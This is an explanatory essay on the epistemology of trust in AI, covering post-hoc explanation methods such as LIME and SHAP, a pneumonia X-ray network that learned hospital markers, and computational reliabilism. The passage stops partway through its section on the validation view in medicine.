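# Can explainability research give a scientific foundation for trust in AI, and what would an AI epistemology need to supply?

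## What has to be justified when we trust an AI system

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The field exists because nobody writes down the rule that a neural network, the most capable kind of AI system, follows. Instead, a training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute answers, until those answers fit a large set of examples. Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will give people good reason to trust such systems. Whether they can is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. A proposed field of AI epistemology would set standards for what counts as knowledge about AI systems and as knowledge gained from them.

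Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to pick out chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, using images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

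This may be because the pneumonia network learned, in part, to recognise X-rays from Mount Sinai. There, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. A second network, which the researchers trained to identify where an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, though most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

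### Four claims about one flag

If the network flags a patient's X-ray, a doctor who "trusts the system" could believe any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

She could believe that this patient's X-ray shows pneumonia, which is a claim about an output. A high AUC gives little support to that claim. Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. At that threshold, only 28% of its flags on the pooled test images were correct. In Indiana, where about one X-ray in a hundred showed pneumonia, only 1.3% were correct.

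She could believe that the network is reliable, meaning that it is right at a stated rate over a stated range of cases. The range matters as much as the rate. When the threshold was set separately for each hospital, 49% of the same network's flags were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH. The pooled figure of 28% is for a mix of patients that no actual hospital receives.

A claim about mechanism concerns how the network gets its scores, such as by responding to cloudy patches in the lungs rather than to the token. Good test results cannot settle this, since ranking by hospital alone also produces them. The network that named hospitals so well doesn't settle it either, because it was not the network that detected pneumonia. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) provides more direct evidence by examining the internal features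 used by a pneumonia classifier. A simple statistical model could use those features to tell two X-ray sources apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Training the features to hide the source reduced this accuracy to 85.0% but did not reliably improve pneumonia detection at a new site.

The better evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia occurred in 5% of patients overall, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 for the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 for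 Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but it is hard to see why the split would matter so much unless the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

Finally, the doctor could believe that the network will behave acceptably in situations where nobody has tested it. This claim can be true when the claim about mechanism is false, and the reverse. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to associate portable scanners with pneumonia might carry over well to other hospitals, since sicker patients get portable scans in many places, and still be of little use to a doctor. Whether the network behaves acceptably also depends on what "acceptably" means. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network at NIH and tested it at Stanford.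 It still ranked X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs) above the others fairly well, with an AUC over 0.82. But with the alarm threshold chosen at NIH, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. A hospital that had checked only the ranking would have been reassured, and would then have missed nearly every edema case by using that threshold.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the score, could reveal individual mistakes. They measured how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added that to the network's own confidence as a warning signal. This never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. In this test, the heatmaps were almost useless as evidence of whether an output was correct, whatever they may reveal about mechanism.

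### Knowledge and justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out the traditional account of knowledge, on which the doctor knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions are not sufficient, and the X-ray network provides a simple example of the kind he had in mind. The doctor believes the network's flag because she has read its excellent test results, and the patient does have pneumonia. But the score was high because of the token, so she is right by luck even though she had a good reason for her belief.

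Justification is not enough for knowledge, but it is the part a person can do something about. Philosophers disagree over where it comes from. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is internal to the believer, which in the most common version means the reasons, evidence and experiences she can find by reflecting. Externalists hold that other facts can count too, including facts she is unaware of. The usual test case comes from Laurence BonJour and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Internalists say he is not justified in believing it. Externalists can point to chicken-sexers, who accurately sort male from female chicks and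 seem to know the sex of each one, yet have no idea how they do it.

Reliabilism is the main externalist view. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The process must be right well over half the time but need not be perfect, and the exact threshold is deliberately vague. Perception and good reasoning meet this standard, but wishful thinking does not. Norman's case is a problem for the view because his clairvoyance is highly reliable, yet his belief seems unjustified. One reply is that people judge a belief by comparing the process behind it with mental lists of processes they already regard as reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles those on the unreliable list.

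The generality problem is a harder obstacle to applying reliabilism to AI. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, and its measured reliability depends on the description. The process behind the doctor's belief could be described as "this network", with an AUC of 0.931, as "this network on Mount Sinai patients", at 0.805, or as "this network on NIH patients", at 0.733. Reliabilism alone does not determine which description to use.

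The word "internal" is also confusing because writers on AI use it for a different distinction. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, contrasts justification internal to the algorithm, which comes from revealing its workings, with justification external to it, which comes from things like its record. Internalists and externalists disagree instead about whether what justifies a belief must be available to the believer. A doctor who has read a careful trial of the network has a reason that is external to the algorithm but available to her, so an internalist can accept it. A doctor whose hospital installed a reliable network without telling her anything about it is in Norman's position. Much of the quarrel about explanation in AI is therefore about which of the reasons people could have are good enough, rather than about internalism and externalism.

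### Why having the weights is not enough

The problem with these systems is usually called epistemic opacity, a term from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could not know them all. Opacity on this definition depends on the person and the time, so the same program can be opaque to a doctor and clear to its programmer, or opaque this year and clear the next.

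In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification and distinguish two ways of failing to know them. A person may lack access to the steps, or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all in the time she has. Someone who understands a processor's circuits and writes a program to print "hello world" can access and survey every step. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 weights, and anyone with the file can print them all and so has access. But a network of this design performs nearly three billion multiplications for each image, and a person doing one a second would need about ninety years to survey them.

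Someone who spent ninety years reading a network's weights would still not know whether it was detecting pneumonia or recognising images from Mount Sinai hospital. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes a similar point about a glass of water. If a computer followed every molecule, we would have a huge amount of data but no way to recognise the properties we care about, such as turbulence or temperature. In the same way, the weights determine everything the network does, but none of them is labelled "hospital". To tell whether the network is detecting pneumonia, we need a different level of description, which no one has worked out yet.

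How much this matters depends on which elements are relevant, and Humphreys leaves that open. He recalls an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display is accurate. Perhaps she doesn't need to know this to justify a claim about reliability. But a claim about mechanism is about what happens in between, so she needs evidence about that, whether from looking inside or from clever experiments from outside.

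### Explanation and understanding

What the doctor gets from an explanation of the flag depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have three main accounts of explanation.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular circumstances. By roughly this standard, the network's arithmetic already explains every flag, because the score follows from the weights and the pixels. That hardly helps the doctor. More generally, deriving a fact does not always explain it. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

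Philosophers such as Wesley Salmon, and later Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, concluded that an explanation has to describe the parts that cause a result, what each part does, and how they produce the result together. For the flag, that would mean finding the parts of the network that respond to the token and tracing how their activity raises the score.

James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) requires less of an explanation. An explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different, and in particular if someone had changed one factor and left the rest alone. If the score drops when we paint out the token and run the image again, the token belongs in the explanation, and we can establish this without examining any weights. The experiment with the five training sets also has this form, except that the intervention was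 on the training data. It explains why the networks turned out as they did, but doesn't explain any individual flag.

A person can receive an explanation without coming to understand what it explains. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the stock example of a child who knows, because someone told him, that faulty wiring caused a fire, but has no idea how wiring could do that. Understanding also comes in degrees, unlike knowledge on the usual view. In Wei's formal logic, knowing why something is so requires an explanation that the person knows to be correct, and ordinary understanding also requires a second explanation of why the first one explains it. A radiologist who learns that the token raised the score knows why the X-ray was flagged. She begins to understand it when she also knows that tokens differ between hospitals and that one hospital had nearly thirty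 times another's rate of pneumonia.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

We rely on a system when we act on its outputs because we expect them to be right. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting a person involves more than relying on them, because someone who trusted can be betrayed when things go wrong, whereas someone who merely relied is only disappointed. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", for which philosophers have proposed goodwill, commitment and responsibility, among others. Many philosophers conclude that we can rely on AI systems, as we rely on cars, but cannot trust them, because they have no goodwill.

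Trustworthiness is a property of the person or system being trusted, and people can trust someone who lacks it. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without medical qualifications, presumably with her patients' trust. People can also distrust someone who is trustworthy, as when prejudice leads them to doubt a competent doctor. The goal should be warranted trust, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness and is caused by it. An explanation that made doctors more confident in both good and bad networks would increase trust without making it more warranted.

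The extra factor could also be trust in the people behind the network. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s and 1990s that scientists know much of what they know by trusting each other. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. Similarly, the doctor can rely on the network while trusting the people who trained and tested it to have used honest data and to have reported the Indiana result along with the good one. This seems the most sensible reading of much of the talk about trusting AI, though it leaves open what those people would have to know to deserve that trust.

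### Four positions on what justifies trust

Most explanations in XAI are post-hoc, which means they account for a model's output after training, usually with a simpler second model or a score for each input feature. LIME, a widely used method, might report that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. One example is CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Mechanistic interpretability is research into the internal causal processes by which a neural network produces its behaviour, such as a group of units that detects the token and contributes to the pneumonia score.

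There are four competing positions on what should justify relying on an AI system. Defenders of explanation hold that a good account of why the system gave its output justifies trust in it. Others, including Durán in his computational reliabilism, hold that well-tested reliability is enough and that nobody needs to understand the system's internal workings. Advocates of mechanistic knowledge reply that people also need to know the internal mechanisms, because tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. Some critics would use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models after the fact.

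## The case that explanations justify trust

When a colleague says a patient has pneumonia, a doctor can ask why. "There is a cloudy patch in the left lung" is a good reason to believe it, and "the X-ray came from Mount Sinai" is a bad one. Defenders of explanation want people to be able to judge AI systems by their reasons too. A high test score doesn't show whether those reasons are good, as the pneumonia network demonstrated.

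### The demand for explanations

DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned this idea into a large research programme. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust includes knowing when to ignore a system. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who has to weed out an algorithm's false alarms before deciding which of its recommendations to pursue.

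DARPA saw the problem as a result of AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read and could print out their steps, but they worked poorly in the real world. Machine learning worked much better but left no readable steps. DARPA suggested three ways to get explanations back: redesign deep networks so that their features make more sense to people, train simpler models, or experiment on a finished model from outside and infer an approximate explanation. It gave LIME as an example of the third approach.

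*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions from a typical user, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Answering the first doesn't automatically answer the second. DARPA seems to have recognised this, because it planned to measure whether explanations helped users do their tasks, and to compare the new systems with existing ones that had only a basic interface. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

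European law requires explanations for a different reason, because people need to know the grounds of a decision to contest it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that fully automates a significant decision about someone must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering changes to the GDPR.

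*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

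It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 as an exception. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

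### How LIME explains a prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain a single prediction of any model without access to its weights. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words or patches. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. This can work because a simple rule may describe a complex model well near one input, even if no simple rule describes it overall.

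In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model that LIME is explaining and πₓ is the weighting by closeness to x. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x. For each altered copy, LIME squares the difference between the two models' scores and multiplies it by the copy's weight, then adds up the results. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the explanation uses at most K words or patches and to infinity if it uses more, so K is a strict limit on length.

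Suppose the pneumonia network gives an X-ray a score of 0.90, and we divide the image into only two patches, one with the metal token and one with a cloudy area of lung. With made-up scores for the altered copies, and weights that halve with each patch removed, LIME would produce this:

| Patches left visible | Network's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and cloudy area | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
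| Token only | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Cloudy area only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The simple model that fits best starts at 0.10, adds 0.54 if the token is visible and adds 0.24 if the cloudy area is visible. Its largest error is on the copy with neither patch, which has the least weight in the fit. A doctor who saw these numbers would learn that the token mattered more than twice as much as the cloudy area. If we set K to 1, LIME would report only the token, and she would not learn that the cloudy area contributed.

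Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour doesn't fit this format. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no patch is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. A weighted sum can also describe the model poorly even close to the input, although LIME can measure how poorly by checking the fit on the altered copies.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method's explanations were true of the model. It used classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were trained to rely on at most ten words for any one review, so the words behind each classification were known. LIME found over 90% of these words. This is good evidence that LIME's explanations are accurate for simple classifiers, but a deep network has no list of correct answers to compare them with.

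### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the other widely used method of this kind. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each member's share is the amount by which the earnings rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features of the input are the members and the model's score is the earnings.

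In the table, the score is 0.18 with neither patch visible. Revealing the token first raises the score by 0.42, to 0.60, and revealing the cloudy area then adds 0.30. Revealing the cloudy area first adds only 0.12, and revealing the token then adds 0.60. The token's Shapley value is the average of 0.42 and 0.60, which is 0.51. The cloudy area's value is the average of 0.30 and 0.12, which is 0.21. The two values sum to 0.72, the difference between the full score of 0.90 and the starting score of 0.18.

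Shapley proved that only this division meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total, members who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings must also equal the sum of their shares in each game. This proof gives SHAP a firmer basis than LIME, whose results depend on how the user chooses to weight the copies.

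Someone still has to choose what replaces a missing patch, such as plain grey or a piece of another patient's X-ray, and the values depend on that choice. An image with 20 patches also has over a million combinations, so SHAP usually has to estimate the values. And a single number per feature hides how features interact. In the example, the cloudy area adds 0.12 without the token and 0.30 with it, but the doctor sees only the average, 0.21.

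### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

In the best-known experiment in favour of explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

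They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight were correct. The classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the photograph, and a wolf for a husky because there was none. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

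Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large change in the right direction. But the study was small, and every student answered twice, so some may have changed their minds because they had more time to think or because the second round of questions made them suspicious. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it could not show whether explanations would help people trust a system that deserves it.

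A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because it included a better and a worse classifier. Both sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first had learned from the original posts, which contained accidental clues. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained the second classifier after removing many such clues. On test posts from the same newsgroups, the first classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the two subjects, the first was right only 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

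Anyone who chose by the newsgroup test would therefore have picked the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people online who had no expertise in machine learning and showed them explanations of a few predictions from each classifier. Most picked the better one. In another experiment, similar participants marked words in the explanations that the first classifier should ignore. Retraining without those words made it more accurate on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time per classifier.

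The web pages were also a test, and they settled which classifier was better, as someone who thinks tested reliability is enough could point out. But the researchers had to think of collecting them. The explanations showed that something was wrong using only the original posts, which may be the strongest practical argument for them. In a hospital, the equivalent would be noticing the token before using the network in Indiana.

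### When an explanation warrants trust

These experiments show that explanations can change how much people trust a system. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Alon Jacovi and colleagues developed this idea for AI in 2021, and *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) discusses it in detail. On Jacovi's account, trusting an AI system means believing it will keep certain "contracts", such as being accurate or not discriminating. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making the system more or less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust changes with it.

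The husky experiment doesn't meet this standard, because the classifier was equally bad throughout and only the information about it changed. The newsgroup experiment comes closer, since people favoured the more trustworthy of two systems.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which a system's trustworthiness can cause a person to trust it. The system can do well in an evaluation that is itself trustworthy, or the person can see that it makes decisions in a way that fits what they already believe about making them well. Explanations are supposed to work in the second way. The students knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so they could see that the classifier was deciding badly.

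Ferrario and Loi understand trust as relying on something with little or no checking, so an explanation contributes to a doctor's trust in a system only if it justifies her belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief also leads her to check the system less.

Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations are unlikely to justify trust for the doctor who uses the system. An explanation does not show how often the system is right. They argue that it would be a mistake to check an explainable model less than an opaque one if the explainable model had passed tests on a small dataset and the opaque one had succeeded on far more, and more varied, cases. Studying the explanation of a suspicious output is also a way of checking the system. A doctor who does this carefully relies on explanations but, in Ferrario and Loi's sense, trusts the system less.

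Developers might still use explanations to find and repair faults before a hospital buys the system. Ferrario and Loi accept this but say that other people can then test the repaired system without explanations. In that case the test justifies the doctor's trust, and the explanations only helped the developers pass it.

They are more hopeful about the patient, who has to trust the doctor and the system together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a mark on the skin is cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. Then a heatmap shows him that the pixels that counted most are far from the mark. He concludes that the system is probably wrong in this case and follows his own judgment. On this view, the public can trust medical AI only if it can rely on doctors not to defer to the AI completely.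 If explanations often help doctors catch errors like this, doctor and system together make better decisions than they otherwise would, and patients have more reason to trust them.

This is the most convincing version of the link between explanation and trust, but it depends on whether heatmaps help doctors detect errors, which philosophy can't establish. The heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues tested on chest X-rays hardly helped to detect errors. Ferrario and Loi themselves ask for studies of how accurate doctors and AI systems are together.

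### Approximate explanations in science

A completely accurate post-hoc explanation of a large network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, and any explanation simple enough to follow will be partly false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts this and argues that partly false explanations can still produce knowledge. Physicists learn a great deal from models without friction, as long as they remember that real surfaces have it. Oh takes the same approach to explanations of AI, claiming that they are true only within stated limits, and calls this "bounded factivity". Oh also requires researchers to form hypotheses from these explanations and test them.

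Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of human pancreas tissue and used heatmaps and similar methods to see what the networks responded to. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also suggested that fat cells might lie closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes. The researchers measured the distances in the tissue and found that the fat cells were closer, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

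This is a success for post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't justify trust in the network. The explanation gave the researchers a good hypothesis about fat cells, but their evidence came from measuring the tissue directly, so their finding would stand even if the heatmaps had misrepresented what the network was doing. Oh is open about being mainly interested in what explanations can teach scientists about the world.

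Oh also replies to critics who would replace opaque models with inherently interpretable ones. Oh argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplified picture of the world, so anyone who accepts one should be willing to accept a simplified picture of a model. The comparison is only partly fair, because a post-hoc explanation can differ from the model, which can itself differ from the world. Oh concedes that the argument rests mostly on one case study and doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be.

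### What the position has to assume

Ribeiro and colleagues say that explanations help people trust and use machine learning effectively "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible", and these two conditions are the argument's main assumptions. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. If a heatmap highlighted the lung while the token was producing the score, the doctor would trust the network for a false reason. A close fit on LIME's altered copies doesn't rule this out, because an X-ray with grey patches is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network may respond to the greyness.

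The other assumption is that people will draw the right conclusion from a faithful explanation, which takes more than understanding what it says. The students who saw that the classifier was using snow concluded that it was wrong, while the diabetes researchers who saw that their network was using unexpected cells concluded that it might have found something new. Both models relied on something people didn't expect, and the explanation alone could not show whether this was a mistake or a discovery. The students already knew enough about wolves to decide, and the researchers went back to the tissue and measured it. A doctor who sees an unexpected heatmap while a patient is waiting may not know enough to decide or have time to investigate.

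## The case that tested reliability is enough

A doctor who has no time to investigate a heatmap can still look up how often the network has been right. People rely on digital thermometers in much the same way, though few know how they work. Durán's computational reliabilism, which adapts Goldman's reliabilism to algorithms, is the most developed version of the view that such evidence is enough to justify trust.

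### Two definitions of justification

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives two rival definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. The first, held by defenders of transparency, requires someone to show, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output. It also requires the person to have reasons to believe that the algorithm really reached it that way. LIME's list of the symptoms behind a flu prediction would be an indirect way to show this. Durán's own definition is that the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

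Durán uses "most of the time" to mean a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup that an unreliable machine made by luck is very little evidence about tomorrow's.

Taken literally, Durán's definition makes justification depend on a fact about the system, whether or not anyone is aware of it. It would then justify the doctor whose hospital installed a reliable network without telling her anything about it. Durán and Formanek had avoided this in 2018 by requiring that a researcher who thinks a method of checking a system is reliable be able to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons will depend on further methods, such as the mathematics behind the check, and Durán and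 Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. Other theories of justification have the same problem, so the objection isn't decisive. But the requirement does make computational reliabilism less radical than it first sounds, because people still need evidence that the system is reliable, even if they can get it without looking inside.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable. The first, verification and validation, checks that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether differently built models agree. In one of their examples, researchers compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into a grid of small areas. If models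 that differ this much predict the same thing, the prediction is less likely to be an artefact of either. The other two sources are the record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

For machine learning, Durán widened the list and sorted it into three types of "reliability indicator". One type, technical performance, covers accuracy and error rates, as well as how developers collected the data, tested the program and dealt with faults. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

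The second type, scientific practice, concerns whether a system uses the concepts and theories of its field soundly. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. It worked from a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so its suggestion was based partly on biology. Durán thinks the same suggestion would have deserved less belief if a system had reached it purely from patterns in data, at least until clinical trials had tested the drug.

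The third type is social scrutiny. After the proposal, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients whose immune systems were already weak. The team that had used BenevolentAI largely agreed, and went on studying the drug for other patients. The scrutiny worked because the critics knew how baricitinib acts in the body. They could name the signalling pathway it blocks and say what else depends on that pathway. Their criticism relied heavily on knowledge of a mechanism, although it was the drug's mechanism and not the algorithm's.

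Durán doesn't treat any indicator as decisive, and he acknowledges that he hasn't said how to weigh them or what to do when they conflict. Two hospitals could therefore agree on all the evidence about a network, disagree about whether it is reliable, and be unable to settle the disagreement using his theory.

Durán compares such indicators with the reasons for relying on a microscope to show that there is nothing mysterious about them. The microscope's makers designed and calibrated it using the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and other scientists have the expertise to challenge what she reports. She doesn't have to trace the light through the lenses. The comparison fits the user's position, since she is no more an expert in optics than most doctors are in machine learning. But some people do understand why lenses magnify, whereas with a large neural network, people understand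 the training procedure but not the rule it produced. The support that optics gives the microscope therefore has no real counterpart for the network.

### The network that sorted faces

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to judge from an ID photograph whether someone was a criminal. They used about 1,850 photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, was 0.954. Durán misreads this as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time.

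Wu and Zhang also labelled the photographs at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than tossing a coin. This suggests that the real labels matched some difference between the two sets of photographs, but it can't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán uses the case to show that accuracy isn't enough for reliability. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, but the network accounted for none of these. Durán calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". The network did well on some of the technical indicators but badly on the scientific ones.

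This verdict may leave a role for explanation. If an explanation showed that the network was relying on the curve of the mouth, that would not support the network's outputs, but it would be an excellent reason to reject them. Durán says that looking inside the network would not help, because it would be circular to justify its outputs by the same functions that produced them. That objection does not rule out using an explanation to reject outputs, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could argue along these lines.

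In this case, though, nobody needed an explanation of the network to reject it. Its only input was a photograph of a face, and nothing we understand about crime gives us good reason to think that a face reveals whether someone has broken the law. The chest X-rays are harder, because each image contained both the lungs and the metal token. We know from medicine that a token is no sign of pneumonia, but we can't learn from medicine whether the network was using the token. When the input mixes good evidence with bad, we can use background theory to reject a system only if we also make a claim about how the system works. The scientific indicators in Durán's theory then seem to require some of the knowledge that his theory was supposed to do without.

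A strict reliabilist could also have rejected the face classifier without any theory of crime, by asking how well it would work on ordinary people. About 40% of the photographs showed criminals. Suppose, for illustration, that the network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else, and that the police use it on 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 90 criminals and 990 innocent people. Only one flag in twelve would be correct, so the network would be useless for this purpose even if it had found a real pattern.

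### Aspirin, lithium and medical AI

Requiring a theory of how a system works before trusting its outputs would rule out much of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is another standard example. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that patients got better and that the usual doses were reasonably safe. Many writers on medical AI think the same kind of evidence should be enough to trust a neural network.

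Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to protect against disease. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. In both cases, patients would have fared worse with a doctor who relied on a good explanation than with one who waited for the trial results.

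Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a doctor is justified in using an opaque AI system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests applied to drugs and medical devices. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view but compare AI with MRI scanners. Doctors can't fully explain how a scanner works, yet they know enough to use it responsibly and to answer for mistakes.

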